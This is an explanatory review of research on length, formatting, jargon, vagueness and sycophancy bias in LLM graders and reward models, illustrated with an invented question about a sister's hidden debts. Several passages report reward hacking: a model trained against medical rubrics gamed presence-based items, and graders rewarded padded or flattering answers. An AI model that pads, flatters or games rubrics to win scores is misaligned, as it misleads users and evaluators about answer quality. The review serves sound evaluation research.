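# Response length and model-graded quality: whether short answers with a clear value stance score well

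## How a model grader scores an answer, and how length enters the score

A model grader is a language model that scores or compares answers written by people or by other language models. The literature also calls it an LLM (large language model) judge. Developers use model graders to rank chatbots, mark open-ended exam answers, and produce the preference labels on which they train the next model, mostly because model graders cost less than human ones. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) paid about five cents per verdict from GPT-4, compared with roughly 75 cents for a human verdict in an earlier project.

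A model grader's score can depend on an answer's length as well as its reasoning. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical answers, longer answers generally did better. This matters most when there is no answer key. A good answer to a question about what someone ought to do may need only a few sentences, giving a value stance (a position on what ought to be done or what matters more) and the reasons for it. The stance is clear if a reader can restate it in one sentence after one reading. It is not obvious in advance whether a model grader will score such an answer well.

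Take an invented case. Someone asks a chatbot, "Should I tell my sister that her husband is hiding debts?" One possible answer is short and takes a clear stance:

> Yes, I would tell her, once you are sure the debts are real. She shares a home and probably a bank account with him, so she could lose money through decisions she had no part in. I would first give him a few days to tell her himself. He may resent you for it, but her right to know matters more than his comfort.

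Another answer of the same length takes none:

> This is delicate, and much depends on the people involved. Honesty matters in families, but so does privacy, and outsiders rarely see how a marriage works. Your sister might or might not want to know. It may help to consider what feels right and how everyone feels, and to act with care whatever you decide.

The "yes" is clear even though it has conditions (make sure, give him a few days). A reader of the other answer could not say whether the writer favours telling her.

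At 300 words, the clear answer opens with the same recommendation and reason as the short version, then adds useful advice on what would count as proof, how to raise it with the husband, and how to start the conversation with the sister, along with a case for waiting if she is in another crisis. The 300-word unclear answer discusses honesty, privacy, loyalty, the need to check the facts, the risk that the sister ends up liable, and the value of a financial adviser. It covers more topics than the short clear answer but contains no recommendation.

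### What the grader receives and returns

In pairwise grading, the model is given a question and two answers, and it picks the better answer or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes the prompt used with GPT-4 and other graders. The prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider. A few sentences later, it includes an instruction not to let length influence the verdict. A model probably can't fully follow both instructions, because adding detail makes an answer longer.

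For the family question, an evaluator might paste in the short clear answer as A and the long unclear one as B, and the grader would return a brief explanation and a letter for its verdict. Most graders that Zheng and colleagues tried favoured the answer shown first, so they ran each comparison twice with the order swapped and counted a win only when the same answer won both times. A system's win rate is the share of questions on which it beats another system.

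In pointwise grading, the model sees the question and one answer and returns a number, from 1 to 10 in the prompt that Zheng and colleagues used. That prompt lists the same factors as the pairwise prompt, including level of detail, but has no warning about length. Grading the four family answers this way takes four calls. Comparing every pair takes six, or twelve with the order swapped, and the gap grows quickly with the number of answers. But single scores may miss small differences between two answers, and they may shift with a different grader. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) connects pairwise grading mainly with collecting preferences, and pointwise grading with work such as educational feedback, where the absolute mark matters.

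The format also affects how easily a surface feature (a property of presentation that can change while the reasoning stays the same) sways the result. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that adding distracting features to answers of matched quality flipped pairwise verdicts more often than absolute scores. The pairwise graders kept picking a winner when they should have called a tie. They were also less accurate when the weaker answer had an assertive tone, which matters when testing answers that take a firm stance.

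Rubric grading breaks the mark into a list of criteria, usually with weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the grader the question, the answer and the list. It returns a yes or no for each criterion with an explanation, and a formula turns the verdicts into a score. Details vary. The grader in *RubricRAG* (2026) takes one criterion at a time, while Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had exam graders choose among defined levels. A rubric for the family question might look like this, with every weight invented:

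| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recommends telling her or not telling her | +4 |
| Mentions that the debts could fall on the sister | +3 |
| Advises checking the facts first | +2 |
| Suggests a financial adviser | +1 |
| Asserts things about the husband that the asker never said | −2 |

Write $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the grader finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The score in Mahmoud and colleagues is then

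$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose an answer meets the top two criteria, misses the next two and makes nothing up about the husband. It earns 4 + 3 points for the criteria it meets and 2 for avoiding fabrication, which gives 9 out of 12, or 0.75. Adding a sentence that suggests a financial adviser raises the score to 0.83. *ExecRubrics* (2026) uses a simpler formula, which divides the weighted sum of the satisfied criteria by the total positive points. Under that formula, the answer without the added sentence gets 7 out of 10. Oddly, a blank page scores 2 out of 12 under the 12-point formula, because it avoids fabrication.

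### Four routes from length to grade

If longer answers get higher grades, the reason is often that they contain more relevant content. The long clear answer, for example, tells the asker how to check the debts and how to begin the conversation, and a good grader should give credit for that. *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes pairs in which the shorter answer is a truncated version of a complete one. All five graders correctly picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

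More information does not always make an answer better, though. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), the accuracy of models grading answers to questions about images dropped to slightly above chance on data where the more informative answer was misleading half the time.

With a rubric, a longer answer also has more chances to meet a listed criterion, whether or not the asker needed the extra material. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight was on items that check for the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 8.6% on items that penalise errors or unwanted content. Among answers to the same prompt, success on the presence items correlated with length at +0.525, while the correlation for the items that penalise faults was almost zero (−0.005). These are correlations across successive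 versions of a model in training, so they cannot show that length caused the higher scores. The invented rubric still makes that explanation plausible, because a long answer that never commits can collect 8 of the 12 points by mentioning the sister's exposure, the need to check and the adviser, and by making nothing up.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the evaluation is for. A clinic that wants every warning sign in the answer needs to measure coverage, the share of the listed points that an answer mentions, and the rubric measures that. The rubric is a problem for someone who wants to measure reasoning quality (how relevant and sound the reasons are, and how well the answer weighs them against each other and ties them to its conclusion), and a stronger grader will not fix it. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model against medical rubrics with a strong grader, then asked three frontier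 models to compare it with the original. With the rubric, they preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%, and the trained version had lost the most on conciseness.

A grader can also reward length itself, so that padding raises the grade even though it adds no new relevant content. For example, two paragraphs on the history of consumer credit would raise the short unclear answer's grade. This is length bias in the strict sense, where length changes the grade while the content stays the same. It is plainly a fault when the grade is meant to measure reasoning.

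Graders can also be biased towards shorter answers. When one answer in a pair had filler added, three of the graders in *Judging the Judges* tended to prefer the longer version, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to prefer the shorter. Claude still chose the complete answer on the truncated pairs, so the paper treats its preference as sensitivity to quality, which seems fair. A grader may reasonably mark down padding because it wastes the reader's time, but it would be wrong to mark down the long clear answer merely because it runs to 300 words. If the asker had requested two sentences, the lower mark would be right because brevity would be part of the task.

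### The tests of 2023

Zheng and colleagues used a "repetitive list" attack to test whether model graders favor longer answers. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased items in front of the originals. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the longer version better in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in 2. In one example, the longer answer defined transcription and translation twice, and GPT-3.5 described it as more comprehensive.

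Saito and colleagues objected that a test of this kind assumes the ideal grader would be indifferent to the extra words. They instead used human choices as the standard, drawn from pairs of conversations that people had already labelled for helpfulness. GPT-4's choices mostly matched the human ones when people had chosen the longer conversation, but matched less often when they had chosen the shorter one. Their measure of bias is the grader's error rate on pairs where humans chose the shorter answer, minus its error rate on pairs where humans chose the longer. Zero means no bias, a positive value means a bias towards long answers, and a negative value means a bias towards short ones. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

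The measure treats the grader as a stand-in for human labellers, so it depends only on whether the model agrees with them, not on whether longer answers deserve to win. Saito and colleagues add that verbosity ought to count in judging an answer, unlike gender or race in other fairness problems. By this measure, a grader that favours long answers exactly as much as people do has no bias. An evaluator who cares about reasoning cannot accept that, because people can be wrong about length in the same direction as the model.

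### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate what length brings from everything else that wins a comparison. They start from the quality $Q$ that an annotator $e$ (here the model grader) finds in an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$, and assume that it has two parts:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

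$D$ is desirability, the probability that the annotator accepts the answer. It is defined to be independent of length and covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxicity. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction. $H$ grows with length. An answer wins when its $Q$ is higher than the other answer's.

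Hu and colleagues ran the test on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers and graded the comparisons, so its ordinary answers have a win rate of 50% by definition. To vary desirability, they prompted GPT-4 for different kinds of answers while keeping the entropy as close as they could to that of the ordinary ones. Biased, contradictory, illogical, rambling and toxic answers won far less than half the time, and answers written for relevance or sound logic won more than half. When they pasted the same answer three times, which triples the length without adding information, the win rate fell below 50%.

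To vary the information mass of its answers, GPT-4 was prompted to give either only the most crucial points or thorough detail. The brief answers won 16% of comparisons and the detailed ones won 66%. GPT-4 also wrote answers to word limits. Those averaging 146 words won 21% of comparisons, those averaging 708 words won 71%, and those averaging 913 words won 67%.

The pasted answers are the most informative result because they show that GPT-4 wasn't simply counting words, although a smaller grader, Llama3-8B, did give them a much higher win rate. The other results show that each part of the equation affects the win rate while the other stays roughly constant, but not that the two parts add up, as the equation requires. Adding a probability to an entropy without any weights is also strange. Asking GPT-4 to be brief also meant asking it to leave things out, so the 16% may reflect missing points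 as much as missing words. Hu and colleagues attribute the dip in the longest answers to a loss of desirability, so desirability does depend on length in practice, despite its definition.

Human raters also preferred detailed answers. Hu and colleagues had 25 people who work with language models judge the same comparisons. The brief answers won 11%, even less than with GPT-4 as the judge, while the detailed ones won 62%. GPT-4's bias toward detail was therefore only a slight flaw for predicting the judgments of readers like these.

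In the example of the sister and the debts, the split between desirability and information mass doesn't settle the most important comparison, which is between the short clear answer and the long unclear one. The short answer plausibly has more desirability and the long one has more information mass, but Hu and colleagues never estimated how much of one makes up for how much of the other. None of their prompts varied only whether an answer takes a position. The closest was the prompt for biased answers, which asked for a viewpoint without justification, and those answers lost.

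## How far length moves grader scores, and in which direction

Researchers have tested dozens of newer graders since those experiments on GPT-4, and the results seem to depend at least as much on how a study measures preference for length as on which graders it tests. In one study, some graders pick the longer of two answers with the same content in most comparisons. In another, which used different graders and a different measure, length has almost no relation to the verdict for any of 21 graders.

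### Padding an answer

The most direct test keeps the content the same and adds words. For *Judging the Judges*, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions, ten each from maths, coding, creative writing, factual questions and instruction following. It then expanded each answer, under instructions to elaborate without adding facts. The originals averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. Because each pair was meant to have the same content, the correct verdict was always a tie.

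The bias score is the share of pairs in which the longer answer won, minus the share in which the shorter one did:

$$b = P(\text{longer wins}) - P(\text{shorter wins})$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the longer answer won more often. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.40, which means the longer answer won 20 more of the 50 pairs than the shorter one did (35 to 15, if there were no ties). Gemini 2.5 Flash scored +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12.

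With only fifty pairs, a grader with no length preference could get a score anywhere between about −0.28 and +0.28 by chance. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are well outside that range, but Claude's lean towards shorter answers amounts to a net six pairs and could easily be noise.

The pairs have two problems. In 16 of them, the "expansion" was shorter than the original. The study kept those pairs and went by actual length, so a vote for the longer text in them is a vote for the original answer, not for padding. The longer text also came first in 34 of the 50 pairs, so a grader that always picked the first answer would score +0.36 regardless of length. The graders showed almost no preference for either position when both answers were identical, but that is an easy case. A more reassuring version of the test ran every pair in both orders, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored +0.32 and Llama +0.56.

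An earlier analysis in the study had mixed up position and length. One of the paper's summary claims is still that every grader prefers concise answers, but the corrected results contradict it.

To make the truncated pairs, which the graders mostly got right, the study cut 25 complete answers, averaging 485 words, to about 40% of their length. Claude's success on these pairs shows that it doesn't simply favor short answers. The result is much weaker evidence about Llama or Gemini, because a grader that always chose the longer answer would also get every pair right. A grader could also detect a defect as large as losing more than half of an answer and still be unable to distinguish a useful extra sentence from a useless one.

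### Asking the grader to be more careful

Those bias scores come from a minimal prompt that asked for a verdict and a reason. *Judging the Judges* also tried a prompt that demanded step-by-step analysis before the verdict. A combined prompt added five criteria (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth), each on a scale from 1 to 5. The combined prompt ran twice, with the answers swapped, and the pair counted as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. An evaluator might hope that all this would reduce the pull of length, but mostly it did the opposite:

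| Grader | Minimal prompt | Step by step | Combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

GPT-4o went from neutral to a fairly strong preference for longer answers, and Claude went from slightly favouring the shorter answer to slightly favouring the longer one. The paper suggests that a more elaborate prompt may lead the grader to see the longer answer as more thorough. The list of criteria makes this plausible, because a grader can reward elaboration under both completeness and reasoning depth. But the criteria can't fully explain the shift, since the step-by-step prompt had none and moved GPT-4o almost as far.

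A drop in ties may explain some of the change in Claude. On MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers with human preference labels, Claude called a tie in 24% of comparisons with the minimal prompt and only 4% with the step-by-step one. A grader that calls fewer ties must choose between equally good answers more often, and extra detail is an easy basis for choosing. This explanation doesn't fit GPT-4o, whose tie rate on the same data rose from 4% to 11%.

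The combined prompt also brought some graders closer to human judgment. Claude's agreement with the MT-Bench labels rose from 58% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71%. An evaluator who chooses a prompt by its agreement with human labels could therefore end up with the one that rewards padding most. No strategy in the study reduced the preference for length across all the graders.

### Answers as models normally write them

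Real answers are rarely padded copies of one another, so the longer one may be better. Saito and colleagues allowed for this by using human choices as the standard.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 model graders with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Both judged each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, with ties allowed. The graders saw every pair in both orders. People preferred the longer answer 60.2% of the time and graders 64.9%, a difference of 4.7 percentage points. Ten of the 12 graders chose the longer answer more often than people did.

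The average doesn't show how strongly the gap between graders and people depended on the difference in length. On overall quality, they differed by only 0.2 points when the two answers were within 25% of each other in length. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, graders favoured the longer one by 9.1 points more than people did. Testing a grader only on answers of similar length could therefore miss the problem.

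Graders favored longer answers more than people did, and the gap varied by criterion. It was 6.5 points for naturalness (which answer was more human-like), 6.2 for both truthfulness and safety, 3.2 for overall quality, and 1.4 for relevance. The small gap for relevance makes sense if people also give longer answers credit for covering more of a request. It is harder to explain why graders would see longer answers as safer.

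When the annotator called a pair of answers a tie and the grader didn't, the grader picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. On safety, where annotators saw no difference in 94.6% of all pairs, the figure was 68.5%. These comparisons are about as close as natural answers come to a padding test, but only one annotator judged each pair, and another might well have seen a difference. Both figures for longer answers also leave out the pairs that the grader agreed were tied.

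Individual graders varied a good deal. GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 11.3 points more often than people did, Llama 3.3 70B chose it 9.9 points more often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 2.8. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, chose it about two points less often than people, but both often failed to return a usable verdict. GPT-5 averaged 3.7 points above people, but its results ranged from 12.4 points above in Spanish to 4.4 below in English. English annotators chose the longer answer only 53.9% of the time, so GPT-5 must have chosen it about half the time.

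A negative figure in this study means that graders chose the longer answer less often than people did, but they can still have chosen it most of the time. The Hindi figure is −2.8 points because annotators chose the longer answer 77% of the time and graders chose it 74.2% of the time. That gap nearly disappears without the three least reliable graders. Each language other than English has at most 20 instructions, and mostly newer models wrote the answers, so Mikhailov and colleagues don't attribute the differences to language itself.

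### Medical and spoken answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* reports some of the largest length effects, and it uses recent graders. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked in the course of their work. The same eight models then graded the answers. Each grader saw all eight answers to a question at once, in random order and without the models' names. It scored them from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked them from best to worst.

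An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. The analysis compares answers to the same question ranked by the same grader and adjusts for which model wrote them, so the result isn't explained only by better models writing longer answers. By comparison, the second-best and sixth-best models were 1.25 places apart in average rank.

Doubling the length was also associated with a 0.59 rise in rubric score. The paper doesn't give the scale, so it is hard to tell how large that rise is. It would be 12% of the range if the score is the 0-to-5 average of the criteria, but only about 2% if it is the 25-point total.

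The effects were larger in simulated consultations, where each model played a clinician talking to a patient in 200 scenarios. Doubling the length was associated with a gain of 1.66 places when graders saw two turns, and between 2.70 and 3.00 places when they saw four or more. Some of this gain must come from content, because a clinician who says more in the same number of turns has probably asked more questions or explained more, which can be better care.

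The graders also scored completeness, which gave them an explicit reason to prefer fuller answers, but this probably wasn't the main reason. When the same graders ranked the answers to 100 of the questions with no criteria at all, they agreed with their earlier rankings on 91.5% of pairs. Content can't always be the explanation either, since the paper cites an earlier clinical experiment in which long answers scored well even when paired with unrelated questions. The physician review was still incomplete when the paper came out, so it is unclear whether doctors would have rewarded the longer answers as much.

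The effect of length also depended on whether a model was grading its own work. On the physicians' questions, a model's unusually long answers gained about half a place more per doubling of length from other graders than from the model itself. The reverse was true in the consultations, where a model's long performances gained more from its own grading than from that of others.

In *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025), people and three audio-capable graders chose between pairs of spoken replies, with length measured in seconds. The longer reply's share of wins exceeded the shorter one's by 12.9 points when people judged, 17.3 with Qwen-Omni-Turbo, 14.2 with GPT-4o Realtime and only 4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

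The paper's numbers don't really support its conclusion that model graders overvalue verbosity more than people do. The +17.3 is for one grader, Qwen-Omni-Turbo. In the terms used for the results from Mikhailov and colleagues, that grader chose the longer reply 58.6% of the time, compared with 56.5% for people, and the margins of error overlap heavily. GPT-4o Realtime was within a point of people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured length less than people did.

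Du and colleagues also compared the duration of replies with their scores. Very short replies scored badly, but beyond some minimum, extra length added little. If written answers follow the same pattern, going from one sentence to four would raise scores much more than going from 300 words to 600. The medical results don't contradict this, because they give an average gain per doubling of length, which doesn't show where the gains stop.

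### The study that found almost nothing

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders from nine providers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 2,391 existing comparisons from MT-Bench, without padding any answers, and calculated the Pearson correlation between the difference in length of the two answers and the grader's verdict. This correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no such relationship.

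The results for every grader fell between 0.0004 and 0.0103. Even at the top of that range, length would account for only about 0.01% of the variation in verdicts. Norman and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to verbosity has fallen substantially over two generations of models, and they recommend that people who validate graders stop emphasizing it under standard pairwise rubrics. They add that they used one prompt and one measure, and that the result doesn't show the problem is solved in general.

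Even with those caveats, the recommendation seems premature, because the correlations are surprisingly small. If a grader picks the longer answer 65% of the time, roughly the average in the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, the correlation between which answer is longer and which one wins is 0.30. Using the exact difference in word count would change that figure, but it is hard to see how it could shrink to 0.01. Even a fair grader would normally show some positive correlation if the better answers in the collection tended to be longer.

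The length correlation may depend on how the calculation treats swapped pairs, because the test showed every pair in both orders. If a verdict records only whether the first or second answer won, while the length difference keeps its original sign after the swap, the two runs cancel out and the correlation is near zero whatever the grader prefers. *Judging the Judges* had to correct a related confusion between position and length. The individual verdicts, which Norman and colleagues say they will release, would show whether this happened here.

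The prompt may also affect whether a grader prefers longer answers. In the padding test, GPT-4o showed no preference for length until the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Norman and colleagues switched off reasoning in models that have it built in, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that all the graders worked under similar conditions. Graders that reason before giving a verdict might behave differently from the ones in this study.

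### The same graders in different tests

All five graders in the padding test are also among the 21, and three of the five are in the study by Mikhailov and colleagues. Comparing these shared graders rules out the simplest explanation for the disagreement, that each study picked different models.

| Grader | Padding score, minimal prompt | Correlation on MT-Bench | Points above people on natural answers |
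|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 | +9.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 | +6.6 |

The correlations don't predict the padding scores. Claude has the highest correlation of the five and the lowest padding score. Llama has one of the smallest correlations but favoured the longer version by a wide margin, so a near-zero correlation doesn't show that a grader will ignore filler.

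Llama favours length in both the padding test and the comparison with people. Claude gave no credit for padding under the minimal prompt, yet it chose longer natural answers noticeably more often than people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave credit for padding under that prompt but chose longer natural answers less often than people did, and much less often when the replies were spoken.

Gemini may use length mainly to break ties. When two answers differ in substance, its choice tends to depend on the substance, and it had the highest average agreement with people of the 12 graders in that study. When the answers differ only in length, as in the padded pairs, it picks the longer one. Its MT-Bench verdicts fit this explanation, since it called a tie in only 3% of comparisons, compared with 24% in the human labels. Claude may give more weight to additional content than the annotators did. Neither study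 tested these explanations, and the prompts differed, so they are guesses.

If length works as a tiebreaker, its effect should be largest between answers of similar quality. That would be a bigger problem for comparing two good models, where most pairs are close, than for catching bad answers.

Shorter answers rarely won outright. Claude slightly preferred them in the padding test, though the margin could be chance, and GPT-4o was practically neutral. Hu and colleagues had found earlier that GPT-4 gave lower scores to answers pasted three times over. In all these cases the extra text added little or nothing. With natural answers, no grader in the studies by Mikhailov and colleagues or Du and colleagues favoured the shorter answer on overall average. The closest were Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose the longer spoken reply 52% of the time, and GPT-5 on English text.

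For the question about the sister's debts, this suggests that the short clear answer might do as well as a padded copy of itself with Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o under a simple prompt, but would probably lose with Llama 3.3 70B. It would have a harder time against the 300-word clear answer, which gives extra advice and is nearly five times as long. That difference in length is in the range where graders' preference for longer answers most exceeded that of humans.

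## Sophisticated wording, formatting, hedging and vagueness

Formatting can affect a grader's choice more than length does. *Judging the Judges* also had the same five graders compare answers in plain prose with the same content in markdown, the code chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. The score works like the padding score, so +1 would mean the formatted version always won. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama 3.3 70B +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10. The paper claims that formatting had a larger effect than length for every grader, but Llama's padding score was slightly higher than its formatting score, at +0.44.

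The formatted answers may have been easier to read. To check this, two people judged 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model graders preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample was small, though, and a larger comparison with human readers, described below, found that people liked lists about as much as models did.

### Rewriting an answer twice

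*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features of answers: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions and then rewrote the answers to increase it. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The sycophancy questions contained an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and the vagueness questions were about research on language processing.

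A model that rewrites an answer tends to change more than it was asked to. It might fix an awkward sentence while adding jargon, and comparing the result with the original would then make the jargon look like the cause of the improvement. The study therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each altered answer again to remove the added feature, and compared the two rewritten versions. Unintended changes from the first rewrite should then appear in both versions, though the second rewrite can introduce others. In the appendix, the instruction for removing structure is mistakenly a copy of the one for removing flattery, which may or may not have affected the experiment.

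Seven models chose between the two versions. Four were reward models, whose numerical scores developers use to train chatbots. The other three were ordinary model graders (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) given a short prompt that had no criteria and allowed ties. Three people also judged each pair by majority vote.

The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. People chose the flattering version about half the time, reward models slightly less often, and the model graders roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

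### Jargon

One sample answer about exercise mentions healthy blood pressure and body weight. Its jargon version refers to "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". People chose the jargon versions in 20.9% of pairs, and the reward models chose them in 47.5%. On average, the reward models were indifferent to jargon, which most readers disliked.

They also disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs, which is about as often as they would by chance. If a model picks the jargon in a share $m$ of pairs, people pick it in a share $h$, and the two choices are unrelated, they disagree on a share

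$$m(1-h) + h(1-m)$$

With $m = 0.475$ and $h = 0.209$, that comes to 0.49. The reward models' preferences among technical answers seem to have been unrelated to readers' preferences.

The readers were members of the public in the US and the UK, but GPT-4o was told to write for a technically proficient audience. Some readers may have disliked the jargon because it wasn't meant for them, and a doctor might have chosen differently. The result is also better evidence about reward models than about model graders, whose choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness.

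### A broad overview without depth

GPT-4o made an answer vaguer by turning it into a high-level overview that touched on more aspects of the topic without explaining any of them. It then made the answer specific again by picking the aspect most relevant to the question and explaining it in more depth, at about the same length. The comparison therefore tests breadth against depth.

The reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time, much more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on over half of the pairs. The model graders also chose it considerably more often than people did. In one example, about research on clarifying questions, the specific answer explains what newer language models made possible, while the vague answer gives a phrase each to objectives, data, methods, evaluation, applications and future prospects. People preferred the specific answer,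 but the preference model scored the vague one higher. The vague answer is also a list of labelled points, so its formatting may have raised its score.

The human judgments in this comparison are weaker evidence than those for the other features. The questions needed specialist knowledge, so three of the paper's own authors did the judging, and they may have recognised the vague versions.

If the result holds for questions about values, the short, clear answer about the sister's debts is at a disadvantage. The 300-word unclear answer is structured much like the vague overviews, with a little on honesty, privacy, loyalty, liability and financial advice. A grader could favour it for its breadth even without giving credit for length. However, a vague answer can still have a clear stance. "Tell her, for all sorts of ethical and practical reasons" is vague only about the reasons.

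### Training the preference away

Bharadwaj and colleagues checked whether these preferences came from the human choices used to train the four reward models. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. The jargon figure is barely above half, so it doesn't explain much unless training exaggerates small tendencies. There is some sign that it does, since on the rewritten pairs the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

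The proposed fix is counterfactual data augmentation, which adds training examples that differ from real ones in a chosen way. The researchers took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon or vagueness, and used GPT-4o to add it to the answer that people had rejected. They then trained the reward model on the altered pairs, with the original winner still marked as better. After enough examples, the model should learn not to reward the feature.

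The reward models' disagreement with people fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but by only 3 for length, which is well within the margin of error. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the reward models had not originally favoured lists or flattery more than people did. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

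The results for vagueness and jargon are promising, but GPT-4o produced both the added training examples and the test pairs with the same kind of instructions, so the reward models may have partly learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of being vague. The added examples also contain no case where the better answer needs a technical term, so the models could learn to penalise technical terms in general. The fix requires retraining, which evaluators who use a closed commercial model as a grader usually can't do, though they can still use the rewriting method to test the grader.

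### Vocabulary in student essays

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a Cambridge-led study from 2026, tested models on ordinary student writing rather than artificially rewritten answers. It used 761 essays that examiners had already marked, written by 125 psychology students at three UK universities. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 marked them again on a scale from 0 to 100. The team tried 27 prompts for each model, some with the full marking scheme, and chose the one that worked best on a fifth of the essays.

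The models gave higher marks to longer essays, and to those with a wider range of words, more complex sentences and more connections between ideas. The examiners' marks were almost unrelated to any of these features. Range of words best predicted the models' combined marks. Its effect was small to medium, and came more from Gemini and Claude than from GPT-5.4. The other effects were small.

Students who reason well may also have larger vocabularies, so a correlation between vocabulary and marks isn't a fault in itself. The contrast with the examiners makes it suspicious, but that contrast could be partly noise. The human marks came from 87 different assignments, and examiners of long essays often disagree. Random variation in their marks would hide a weak relationship with vocabulary. The models were much more consistent, giving 84% to 99% of essays the same mark when they marked them again.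 The team also didn't alter any essays, so the study can't show that replacing plain words with rarer ones would raise a mark.

Combining marks from several models probably wouldn't solve the problem. The three models agreed with one another more closely than their combined marks agreed with the examiners', and the combined marks were still related to vocabulary in the same way.

Human readers can react badly to needlessly long words. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) replaced words in graduate school application essays with the longest alternatives in a thesaurus, and student readers became less willing to admit the applicants. Because such substitutions can produce words that don't fit, he also compared two existing translations of a passage from Descartes. Readers of the more complicated one thought the author less intelligent.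 In another experiment, replacing long words in a dissertation abstract with shorter ones raised readers' opinion of the author. Oppenheimer argued that people find text with needlessly long words harder to process and hold the difficulty against the writer.

These experiments are consistent with the examiners' apparent indifference to vocabulary, because Oppenheimer tested needless complexity and the psychology students may have needed their words. But they suggest that a grader that rewards long words for their own sake would agree less with human judgment.

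### Doubt and certainty

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of phrases such as "I'm not sure" and "I am confident that" in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). Linguists call these phrases epistemic markers. In the pairwise test, each grader had to pick the correct answer from a correct and an incorrect one, and the researchers added phrases to either or both. The table gives the share of correct choices when only the correct answer had a phrase added:

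| Grader | No phrase | Certainty added | Doubt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 67.4% | 46.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 83.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 89.8% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 90.9% | 88.3% |

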